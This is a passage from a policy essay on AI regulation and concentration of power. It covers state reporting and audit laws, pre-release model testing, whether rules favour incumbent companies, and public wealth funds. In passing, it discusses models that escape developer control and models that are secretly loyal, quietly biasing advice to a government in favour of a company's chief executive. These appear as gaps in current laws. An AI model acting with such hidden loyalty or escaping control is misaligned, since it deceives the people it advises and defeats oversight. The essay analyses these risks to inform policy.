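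New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its July rate. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit could come too late if AI research sped up sharply.

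These laws largely do not address concentrated power. SB 53 requires companies to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by AI without meaningful human oversight, or AI that escapes the control of its developer or user. An obedient model that quietly biases its advice to a government in the chief executive's favor falls outside this definition. SB 53 also protects only employees whose jobs involve such safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovered a model's secret loyalty might have to rely on other laws.

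Rules for AI tend to apply late in a model's life. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites MIT research that found regulators concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring. By then a developer has already chosen what the model will do and whose orders it will follow.

Legislators could fix some of this by requiring companies to report who can use their strongest internal models, how much compute those people get and whose instructions the models put first. Forethought recommends making as much of this information public as possible and sharing the secret parts with auditors, officials and legislators from all the major parties, so that a company and a president could not easily hide an arrangement between them.

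### Testing before release

Amodei thinks transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, AI escaping human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

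Either a government agency or private testers approved by the government could do the testing. Private testers might go easy on companies that could hire them again. The FAA took a similar risk when it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning testers to companies and paying the testers from a fee charged to all the companies.

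Allowing the government to block a model only for four dangers is meant to keep officials from blocking one because they dislike its politics. Amodei also asks for protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He has good reason to ask, because the June order that made Anthropic withdraw its best models gave no details of the danger.

But the four dangers do not include a model that is secretly loyal to its maker. Adding a test for that would be worthwhile, but it should explicitly forbid hidden loyalty to anyone, because a president could use a vaguer test to demand loyalty to himself.

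Blocking a release could concentrate power further, because the company would still have the model while competitors and customers could not use it. A better law would also restrict the model's use inside the company until the model passed the required tests. Staff could study and repair it but not use it to build the next one.

### Do these rules protect the incumbents?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, by Clyde Wayne Crews Jr., argues that plans to regulate AI tend to favor a few dominant companies. Small companies have fewer people to handle reports and audits, and officials who work closely with large companies may come to protect those companies. Crews repeats *The Economist*'s observation that alarm about AI can help the business of leading AI companies.

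Supporters reply that the laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company that had just reached the threshold, but 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its July rate. A newcomer trying to catch up with the leading companies already has to spend billions on chips, though, so the cost of compliance would hardly affect its chances.

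Exempting small companies also exempts some very capable models. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the threshold, yet its models are among the best open-weight ones. A threshold based on compute alone, like Amodei's, would cover more such models, but it would also cover start-ups that have spent heavily and sold nothing.

The objection that rules protect the leading companies is stronger against release permits than against reporting rules. A start-up spending $300 million a month would spend $600 million waiting for a two-month test, while an established company could keep selling its older models. Regulators should therefore have firm deadlines for completing tests. Rules on internal use are the least likely to protect the leaders, because the company furthest ahead gains most from secretly using its best model.

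Crews would rather rely on competition, contracts and private insurance, and limit how the government uses AI. But insurance would not help if a company took over the courts, because nobody could enforce a claim. His worry about governments is still reasonable, and Amodei partly shares it.

### Would owning shares give the public power?

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund. Businesses and the government would put in the initial money, and every citizen would own a stake in the growth that AI produces.

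Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that this would tie companies more closely to the state and expand the welfare state when greater wealth should make it less necessary. A government that earned money from a few AI companies might also hesitate to break them up or let competitors undercut them. Crews expects competition to spread the gains more widely. That may happen through lower prices, but these are little help to people who have lost their income.

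The payments could be small at first. Bilanz reports that in October Anthropic announced a plan to put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for nonprofits or other ways of supporting its mission. At the $2 trillion valuation the company was seeking, those shares would be worth $100 billion. If Anthropic gave them to the American public instead, each person's stake would be worth about $290 and, at a 4 percent annual return, would pay about $12 a year. If a public fund owned 10 percent of AI companies worth $50 trillion, each person would get around $590 a year at the same return.

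Owning shares would not necessarily give the public any control. Even if a public fund bought every Class A share of Anthropic, it would have only 49.9 percent of the general votes and no say over the four board seats reserved for the trust.

People also need political power to keep the payments coming, because a government that no longer needed their votes could stop paying. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state supreme court ruled the next year that he could. Alaskans could still respond by voting, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger dividends.

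Money without votes therefore can't prevent lock-in. But while courts and elections still work, money could help people resist by letting them pay for lawyers, newspapers and political campaigns without depending on an employer or an AI company.

A public fund could hold voting shares in the companies, but if the president appointed the managers who cast its votes, he could use them to gain control of the companies. Citizens could instead elect the managers in a separate vote, and the law could bar officials from giving them orders. The companies would also have to give the fund's shares real power over the board. The terms of the shares can matter much more than their number. For example, the Chinese state's 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main subsidiary came with a board seat.
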